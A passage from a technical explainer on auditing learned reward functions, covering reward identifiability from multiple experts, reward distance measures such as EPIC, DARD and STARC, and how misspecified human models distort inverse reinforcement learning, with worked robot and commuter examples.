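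for every state and action. The left side is a change to the reward that the first expert's behaviour can't reveal, and the right side is one that the second expert's behaviour can't reveal. If the two sides can match, neither expert shows the change. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: the reward is impossible to identify if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Constant functions always match, and they only add a constant to the reward. If a match is possible only when $u_1$ or $u_2$ is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant.

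Rolland and colleagues turned this into a calculation. For each action $a$, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as tables $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$, and stack the results:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1$$

The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for each unknown state value of each expert. Its rank is the number of linearly independent columns, so a rank of $2n - 1$ leaves one degree of freedom, the constant. The condition is necessary and sufficient. If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount rates, the condition simplifies to requiring that the tables $T_{a_1} - T_{a_2}, \dots, T_{a_1} - T_{a_k}$, stacked vertically, have rank $n - 1$. This means that the choice of action has to make enough difference to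 where the expert ends up.

Suppose a robot can be in a storeroom or an office, and at each step the operator either leaves it where it is or sends it to the other room. One candidate reward gives 2 points for each step that begins in the office. Another gives 1 point for each step that ends there. With a discount rate of 0.5, 2 points on the next step are worth 1 point now, so both rewards make choosing the office worth 1 point more than choosing the storeroom. An operator with a temperature of 1 chooses the office 73.1% of the time under either reward. The two rewards differ only by shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to 2 in the office and 0 in the storeroom.

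A second operator has the same goals but a discount rate of 0.9. Under the first reward the office is now better by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so this operator chooses it 85.8% of the time. Under the second reward the advantage is still 1 point and the frequency is still 73.1%. More generally, if we shape the first reward with $\Phi = b$ in the office and the original discount rate of 0.5, the second operator's advantage is $1.8 - 0.4b$. Each $b$ predicts a different frequency, so the second operator's choices settle it. The rank condition agrees:

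$$T_{\text{stay}} - T_{\text{move}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is the negative of the first, so the rank is 1, which is $n - 1$ for two rooms.

An auditor who can't find a second operator could ask a judge to compare single steps instead. Under the first reward, a step from the office to the storeroom earns 2 points and the reverse step earns 0. Under the second, they earn 0 and 1, so the two rewards rank the steps in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments can determine the reward for every possible transition, but this requires unlimited comparisons and a judge whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

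### When several experts are not enough

Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on a grid of 100 squares in which the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring square. Two experts with the same discount rate, one facing random moves 40% of the time and the other 20%, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same grid with different discount rates were also enough.

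Conditions in these experiments are more favourable than in most audits. The method assumes that the auditor knows each expert's discount rate and temperature, and that the experts share a reward. Estimating the transition probabilities is also a problem, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far it is from losing a further rank. If each estimated table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, this value must exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, or about $2.55\varepsilon$ with four actions and discount rates of at most 0.9. Cao and colleagues add that the recovered reward is very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies when the matrix is close to losing rank.

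In some tasks, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the robot's reward includes 5 extra points on rainy days, whatever the robot does. Nothing it does affects the rain, so the 5 points never affect a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable like rain, which changes over time independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Their example is a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls at random. In their version with 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed. After assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly. That result relies heavily on the assumption, and an auditor may not know the right quantities.

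An auditor may not need the exact reward, though, if the aim is to use it in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward which fits the observed experts is safe to use there if and only if observing another expert in that environment would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent and makes it impossible to fully identify the reward. After four experts with different wind patterns, further experts did not narrow the set. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it under a new wind pattern learned the same policy as one trained on the true reward.

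## How can a learned reward be compared with one inferred separately from the expert?

A reward that IRL infers from the expert can also serve as a reference for judging a candidate. This comparison has four steps:

1. Run IRL on the expert's demonstrations, preferably ones that played no part in training the candidate.
2. Choose a sample of steps on which to compare the two rewards. Each step consists of a state, an action and the next state.
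3. Rewrite both rewards in a standard form, so that differences which can't affect behaviour disappear.
4. Measure the distance between the standard forms, and look for the steps where they differ most.

Once the auditor has the inferred reward, they don't have to train an agent on the candidate reward. This saves time and rules out a badly trained agent as the cause of a bad result.

### Why subtraction and correlation mislead

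The robot from the previous section, which moves between a storeroom and an office, shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose the discount rate is 0.5. Reward A gives 2 points for each step that begins in the office, and reward B gives 1 point for each step that ends there. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the best policy under both is to go to the office and stay.

Reward C gives 2 points for each step that begins in the office and subtracts 1.5 for each step that ends there. Choosing the office now loses 1.5 points and gains 2 on the next step, which are worth only 1 after discounting. The robot should therefore stay in the storeroom under C.

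| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom to storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storeroom to office | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Office to storeroom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Office to office | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the rewards step by step gives a root-mean-square difference of 1.22 between A and B but only 1.06 between A and C, so C looks closer to A even though it leads to the opposite behaviour. The same method gives a difference of 12.7 between A and a copy of A multiplied by 10.

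Correlation solves the scale problem, since A and its copy have a correlation of 1. But A has a correlation of 0 with B, the equivalent reward, and 0.8 with C, the opposite one, so an auditor who relied on correlation would reject B and accept C.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a canonical form:

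$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for a step out of $s$ and adds the discounted average for a step out of $s'$. The last term is a constant. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way.

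Under reward A, a step out of the office earns 2 points on average, a step out of the storeroom earns 0, and the overall average is 1. The canonical reward for going from the storeroom to the office is therefore 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for every step that ends in the office and −0.5 for every step that ends in the storeroom. Reward B gives the same numbers. Reward C gives −0.25 for steps that end in the office and 0.25 for steps that end in the storeroom.

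EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

| Compared with A | Root-mean-square difference | Plain correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiplied by 10 | 12.7 | 1 | 0 |
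| B | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.06 | 0.8 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues also compared rewards by correlating the returns of whole episodes. In a task where an agent moves along a line from varying starting points, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards that differed only by shaping. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001.

A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_B$ is an optimal policy for $R_B$, then

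$$J^*(R_A) - J^{\pi_B}(R_A) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

The left side is the optimality gap of $\pi_B$ under $R_A$. On the right, $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the reward. $K$ is large enough that no step is more than $K$ times as common under either reward's optimal policy as in the sample. The bound is loose. In the two-room example, $K$ is 4 and the right side is about 181 times the distance, but no policy can lose more than 2 points. The bound is therefore useful to the auditor only when the distance is below about 0.01.

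The main experiment used a maze in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards with several methods and measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward. They then trained agents on the learned rewards, both in this maze and in a second one with the wall in a different place.

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance from true reward | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
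|---|---|---|---|
| No learning (the true reward) | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Numerical reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separated the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes. But the two bad rewards came from IRL, which is the method the auditor would use to make the reference. The IRL algorithm also trained a policy alongside each reward, and those policies did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. So a policy that does the task well is no proof that the inferred reward is a good one to train on. If the auditor had used the worse IRL reward as the reference, the nearly perfect reward learned from labels would have been at least 0.78 − 0.04 = 0.74 away from it. (EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances can be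 subtracted like this.)

The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random exploration seldom got that far, so the distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on random behaviour, and it was practically zero on expert behaviour. A mixture of random and expert behaviour reached the false goal more often and gave a distance of 0.40. An agent trained on Mirage did as badly as one trained on the worst IRL reward. An auditor who compares rewards only on the expert's recordings can miss a fault like this completely.

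### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates the reward on steps that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. A written formula usually gives a sensible value for such a step, but a neural network trained without such steps may give almost any value.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It uses a model of the environment to choose the steps:

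$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term can still include impossible steps, because a state reachable from $s'$ may not be reachable from $S'$. However, these states are usually close together. Shaping still cancels, and DARD computes the final distance with the same correlation formula as EPIC.

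Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In one, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. A network trained on reward labels produced agents that did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, but EPIC put it 0.69 from the true reward, close to the value for an unrelated one. DARD gave 0.03. In the other simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target:

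| Reward learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, while EPIC ranked them in the wrong order. But the DARD distances differ far less than the returns do, so it would be hard to choose a pass mark from them.

DARD needs a good model of the environment, and its results may not hold if the environment changes. It also works badly when all the steps available from a state have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a tiny distance at a time towards a goal. Noise in the learned reward can then be larger than the differences between steps.

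### STARC and lost return

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a different problem with EPIC. A reward can vary for reasons outside the agent's control, and this variation can dominate the correlation. Suppose it rains on half of the two-room robot's steps, at random, and the robot gets 20 points for each step that begins in rain. One reward adds this bonus to reward A, and the other adds it to the negative of A. The first favours going to the office and the second favours staying away, but the EPIC distance between them is only 0.10 because both include the same rain bonus.

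STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that avoids this. One member uses the standard form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. The formula gives the advantage of taking action $a$ once over following $\pi$ from the start. The rain bonus cancels because it is the same for every action. Averaging over next states also removes differences like the one between the second commuter's two rewards, which gave different scores for making and missing the connection but had the same average. The last steps are to divide each standard form by its size, which removes scale, and to measure the distance between the results.

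A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J^{\pi_1}(R_1) - J^{\pi_2}(R_1) \le U \Big(\max_\pi J^\pi(R_1) - \min_\pi J^\pi(R_1)\Big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

The left side is the return that an agent loses under $R_1$ by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so a small distance $d$ means that the loss is a small share of that difference. $U$ is a constant for a given environment and choice of distance. A lower bound of the same form also holds with a smaller constant, so a large distance guarantees that some switch that does not lower the return under $R_2$ loses a lot under $R_1$. EPIC provides neither the upper nor the lower bound.

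In their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between each distance and the return lost by optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC figure to 0.873.

Results in a continuous robot-arm task were less precise. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The order was right, but sampling noise had inflated the distances. It would make sense for an auditor to first measure the distance between the candidate and a shaped copy of itself, to find out how large a distance noise alone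 can produce.

The guarantees hold for one environment at a time. When the delivery robot has only two routes to choose from, the STARC distance between rewards with wet-tile penalties of 3 and 10 is 0 in the first building. In the second, the two rewards favour different routes, so the distance is as large as it can be. The auditor should therefore compute the distance for the building where the robot will work.

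### Evaluations and successors since 2025

Recordings often cover only a small part of an environment. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how missing steps distort EPIC's results. They added random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times and computed the canonical reward for one step each time. The result was always the same when the sample included every step. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

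Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds averages to the canonical form so that shaping largely cancels even when many steps are missing. They also used it to classify agents by the rewards that IRL inferred from each agent's behaviour. SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at giving small distances between rewards from the same agent and large distances between rewards from different agents.

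*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for systems that use a language model to write and revise reward code. On ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between these systems' rewards and the benchmark's own reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But within a task, EPIC distance did not predict how well the trained agents scored. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four simulated movement tasks.

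Several things could explain this. The study measured only the best reward from each round, which may have left too little variation for the distance to predict anything. It also sampled steps from a competent policy, which can hide faults elsewhere, as Mirage did. EPIC also doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. A reward given only at the goal and a shaped version with hints along the way have an EPIC distance of 0, but an agent with limited training time may succeed only with the hints.

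Other recent work uses EPIC as a routine check against a known reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied it to vision-language models used as reward functions, and found that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses plain correlation instead, on the grounds that EPIC reduces to it when rewards depend only on the state. This is correct, because the canonical form of such a reward is $\gamma$ times the next state's reward minus the average. However, the benchmark computes the distance within each trajectory and then averages, so a model could score every step of a bad trajectory above every step of a good one and still get a perfect result.

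### What the comparison adds

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these distances as particularly suitable for datasets that contain the true rewards. An auditor does not have the true reward and must use an inferred one instead, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The comparison is most useful for finding where two rewards disagree. Suppose the delivery robot's candidate reward ignores water and the inferred reward has a wet-tile penalty of 3. If $\pi$ chooses between the two routes by coin toss, the STARC standard form gives the short route an advantage of 1 under the candidate and −0.5 under the inferred reward. Both advantages are 0 everywhere else, because the robot has no other real choice. The auditor learns that the rewards disagree about which route to take, and can then look along the two routes for the cause.

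A disagreement doesn't show which reward is wrong, because the inferred reward is only one member of the feasible set. If the candidate's penalty of 3 is correct but IRL infers 10 from the first building, the candidate will look completely wrong in the second. Searching the feasible set for the reward closest to the candidate doesn't help if the candidate passes the direct test, because the closest reward is then the candidate itself. The comparison adds information only if the auditor has a good reason to prefer the inferred reward to the others that fit, such as data from a second building.

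The inferred reward may also reflect the expert's habits. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inferred separate rewards from different ways of reaching a target with a robot arm. The true reward didn't depend on the arm's configuration, so each inferred reward was far from it. Taking the highest of the inferred rewards at each step gave a result closer to the true reward. An auditor with only one expert might think that expert's way of reaching the target was part of the task.

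Agreement between the two rewards is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share a mistake. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. This argument is weaker when the methods share data or assumptions. If two rewards each have a 10% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that both contain it is 1% if the errors are independent, but can be as high as 10% if the errors have a common cause.

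For example, suppose the first commuter takes the direct train because she can't risk an 80-minute journey, and doesn't mind changing trains at all. One reward comes from IRL on her journeys and another from asking her which routes she prefers. Both methods assume that she cares only about averages, so both explain her choices with the same penalty for changing, say 10 points, and the distance between the two rewards is 0. Then the railway introduces a 52-minute route with a guaranteed connection. The new route scores −62 under both rewards, below the direct train's −60, but she would take the new route.

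Using different people's data would not reveal this error if they also dislike risk. The auditor could repeat the IRL with a behavioural model that allows for risk, or look for journeys where changing trains carries no risk of a long delay.

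## What does it show when a reward fails?

A reward fails when the expert's gap under it is larger than the auditor's threshold. To compute the gap, the auditor has to assume which actions the expert can take, where those actions lead, how much the expert discounts later rewards, what the expert knows, and how reliably the expert acts on what they want. A failure shows that the reward or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the auditor can't tell which from the gap alone.

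### Correct rewards that fail

Under the delivery robot's reward, the short wet route returns $8 - w$ and the long dry route returns 6, where $w$ is the wet-tile penalty. Suppose the operator's real penalty is 3, but they take the short route by mistake on 10% of runs. Each mistake loses 1 point, so the correct reward has a gap of 0.1 and fails an exact test. Under the reward that ignores water, each mistake earns 8 points instead of 6, which reduces that reward's gap from 2 to 1.8. A test that allows any gap up to a threshold between 0.1 and 1.8 would still accept the correct reward and reject the one that ignores water.

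Now suppose the operator never slips, but the short route was closed for repairs when they made the recordings. The $w = 0$ reward has a gap of 2 only because the auditor is comparing the operator with a route nobody could take. Without that route, the best available return is 6, so the gap disappears and the recordings provide no evidence about water. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of the expert's options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

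False beliefs can do similar damage. Suppose the real penalty is 1.5, so the short route is better, with a return of 6.5. The operator thinks it crosses two wet tiles, expects it to return 5, and always takes the long route. The correct reward has a gap of 0.5, and an auditor who assumes the operator's beliefs are true will infer a penalty of at least 2. Slips vary from run to run, but this mistake repeats every time, so more recordings make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

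The auditor may also use the wrong discount rate. Suppose the operator doesn't discount, but the auditor's software uses a rate of 0.9. Discounting lowers the long route's value more because the 10 points for arriving come two steps later. With $w = 3$, the short route is now worth 4.1 and the long route 3.85, so the correct reward has a gap of 0.25.

Finally, the operator may know something the auditor doesn't. Suppose the tile is dry on 40% of runs and the operator can see on the robot's camera whether it is. They take the short route for 8 points when it is dry and the long route for 6 when it isn't. An auditor who thinks the tile is always wet scores the short runs at 5, which gives an average of 5.6 and a gap of 0.4, although the operator chose the better route every time.

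Hidden information can even make the estimated gap negative. Suppose the auditor has the correct score for each run but searches only among policies that ignore the tile's condition. The best of these always takes the short route and averages 6.2, while the operator averages 6.8. If the estimate is too far below zero to be explained by sampling error, the expert could probably do something the auditor's model leaves out.

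| What the auditor doesn't know | Correct reward | Gap the auditor computes | Reward the operator really loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator slips on 10% of runs | $w = 3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Short route was closed | $w = 0$ | 2 | 0 |
| Operator thinks there are two wet tiles | $w = 1.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator doesn't discount | $w = 3$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Operator can see when the tile is dry | $w = 3$ | 0.4 | 0 |

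### Preferences and mistakes

An auditor can't distinguish a wrong reward from a mistaken expert using behaviour alone, even if the auditor knows the expert's policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner is a behavioural model that includes all the person's skill and all their biases. For any reward and any policy, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. At least four pairs explain why the robot's operator always takes the long route:

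- They dislike water ($w = 3$) and choose the best route.
- They want nothing, and take the long route out of habit.
- They get a point for each action that they in fact take and none for any other, and always choose the highest immediate reward.
- They have the exact opposite of the $w = 3$ reward, so they like water and delays, and always choose the worst route by their own standards.

Recordings from more buildings can't rule out the last pair, because an operator who wants the opposite and always fails to get it behaves exactly like the first operator in every building.

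Preferring the simplest explanation may not single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can extract the policy from any pair that explains it, by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn the policy into the habit pair or the copying pair. Those two pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

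Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the habit and copying pairs, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a program would need extra information to settle on one view.

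They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. The sensible pair may be complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces everything a person does might work by calculating what they want and where they go wrong. Simplicity would then favour the sensible pair over the habit and copying pairs. It would not favour it over the opposite pair, though, because in a programming language with commands for both "maximise" and "minimise", a planner that picks the best action is no shorter than one that picks the worst.

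A tie like this matters because a machine built to satisfy the operator's preferences would act in opposite ways under the two rewards. In physics, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. In a narrow task, the assumptions can be modest. For example, an auditor can rule out the opposite pair by assuming that the operator would rather complete a delivery than not, and usually does what they intend.

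The auditor can also set the operator a task with a known goal, such as reaching the office as fast as possible and ignoring water. If the operator still takes the long route, they may not know about the short one. This test assumes they adopt the stated goal and make similar mistakes in their normal work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

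A bias known to the auditor can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person near a hole could go for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, which reveals their preference.

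The main danger is that an auditor can always explain away a failure, because any reward fits the expert's behaviour under some planner. Each explanation therefore needs evidence of its own. If the expert avoided a short route, for example, a maintenance log showing that the route was closed is good evidence, but it isn't enough that a closure would explain the behaviour.

### How small errors can become large ones

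In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) compare the three standard behavioural models when data are unlimited. They find that exact optimality is highly sensitive to errors, Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate ones, and maximum causal entropy is somewhere in between.

The underlying paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact condition for the Boltzmann model. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies in the expert's environment as long as the expert takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The relative probabilities of the other actions don't matter.

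The operator who slips on 10% of runs meets this condition, even if they slip equally often when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and a fixed cost of 1 point per step, choosing the long, dry route 90% of the time implies that its reward is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. The auditor therefore infers a penalty of 4.2 instead of 3, and the dry route still scores higher. But in a building where the dry route takes 4 extra steps, it would score higher under the inferred penalty even though the wet route is better under the real one.

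A wrong $\beta$ is harmless if the scale of the whole reward can vary, because the inferred reward is then a multiple of the true one. If the auditor fixes the penalty for each step, as above, the error makes the inferred wet-tile penalty wrong.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure how large the resulting errors can be, using a STARC distance scaled so that opposite rewards are 1 apart. They prove that mistaking one discount rate for another, however close, can give an inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

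The reason is that a reward can work like a loan, with points gained on one step and lost on the next. Suppose the two-room robot gets 180 points for each step that ends in the office, loses 200 for each step that begins there, and gets 1 for each step that ends in the storeroom. At a discount rate of 0.9, losing 200 points on the next step is equivalent to losing 180 now, so going to the office gains nothing and the storeroom is better by 1 point. An auditor who assumes a rate of 0.89 values that loss at 178, so going to the office seems to gain 2 points, 1 more than the storeroom. If the robot starts in the storeroom and the operator keeps it there, this auditor computes a gap of about 9 points under the operator's real reward.

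Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. If the scores for making and missing a connection differ by 1,000 points, misestimating the chance of missing it by one percentage point changes the route's average score by 10 points.

Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed policy can correspond to a large error in the reward. Suppose the robot's only choice is which route to take, and compare penalties of 1.99 and 2.01. A Boltzmann-rational operator with $\beta = 1$ takes the long route on 49.75% of runs under the first penalty and 50.25% under the second. The auditor would need a huge number of recordings to tell the two apart, but the optimal route is different under each, so the STARC distance between the rewards is 1. They prove that no behavioural model whose predictions change continuously with the reward can rule out such errors unless the auditor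 restricts the possible rewards.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the wet-tile penalty, and measure error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. By this measure, penalties of 1.99 and 2.01 differ by only 0.0004.

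Hong and colleagues begin by proving that, in any task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. But the proof changes the person's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice.

Their positive result assumes that the choice probabilities of both the real person and the model are "strongly log-concave" in the parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. A constant $c$ measures how sharply the logarithm of each probability curves as the parameters change. With $\theta^*$ for the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, the bound is

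$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert_2^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the model predicts under the true reward, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The right side averages this divergence over the states the person visits.

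For example, suppose an operator with a penalty of 3 takes the long route on 79% of runs, where the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ predicts 73.1%. The divergence is 0.0093. If the auditor knows that the penalty is between 0 and 4, $c$ is about 0.105, so the bound on the squared error is 0.18 and the inferred penalty should be off by at most about 0.42. With plenty of data, the inferred penalty is about 3.32, which is within that limit. But if penalties up to 12 are possible, $c$ drops to 0.000045 and the bound rises to about 410, which is useless. At high penalties the operator almost always takes the long route, so the recordings are nearly the same for different penalties.

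Hong and colleagues tested the idea on small grid worlds with lava, where a simulated person either underestimated how often they would move in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. The reward error rose gradually as the person's behaviour moved away from the assumed model. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander with simulated biases. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity, and the reward error shrank as the assumed model moved closer to that policy. Each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad.

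Skalse and Abate object to several of these assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, although many rewards usually fit equally well. They also give no general way to tell when log-concavity holds. They acknowledge both limits and warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference.

The two sets of results can both be true because they cover different rewards and measure error differently. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, including ones with enormous loans, while Hong and colleagues restrict the rewards to a family in which the data identify the parameters. Hong and colleagues' bound for a wrong discount rate also grows with the largest possible reward, so it allows large errors in cases like the loan. The size of an error also depends on how it is measured. Confusing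 penalties of 1.99 and 2.01 makes the robot take the wrong route, but the numbers are almost equal and the robot loses only 0.01 points.

A reward with a few known features and limited weights is closer to the case Hong and colleagues describe. A large neural network is closer to the case Skalse and Abate describe, since many parameter settings can fit the same behaviour. Small errors in the observed behaviour also affect the direct test less than they affect a comparison with an inferred reward. If the operator changes route on 1% of runs, a fixed candidate's gap changes by at most 1% of the difference between the two routes.

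### Does any reward in the class fit?

Before adjusting a reward that has failed, an auditor should check whether any reward of the same form could pass. Economists have a similar test for whether a shopper's purchases, given the prices, are consistent with maximising some fixed utility function. Afriat (1967) gave the conditions, and Varian (1982) put them in a form that is easy to check.

Suppose tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2 on Monday, and a shopper spends 5 on one tea and two coffees. Two teas and one coffee would have cost only 4, so she seems to prefer what she bought. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends 5 on two teas and one coffee, although Monday's purchase would now cost 4. No fixed utility function that always increases with more tea or coffee can explain both days. With more purchases, the test also covers longer cycles of contradictory preferences. Afriat also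 proposed measuring a shopper's inconsistency by the share of her budget she appears to waste, which is 20% here.

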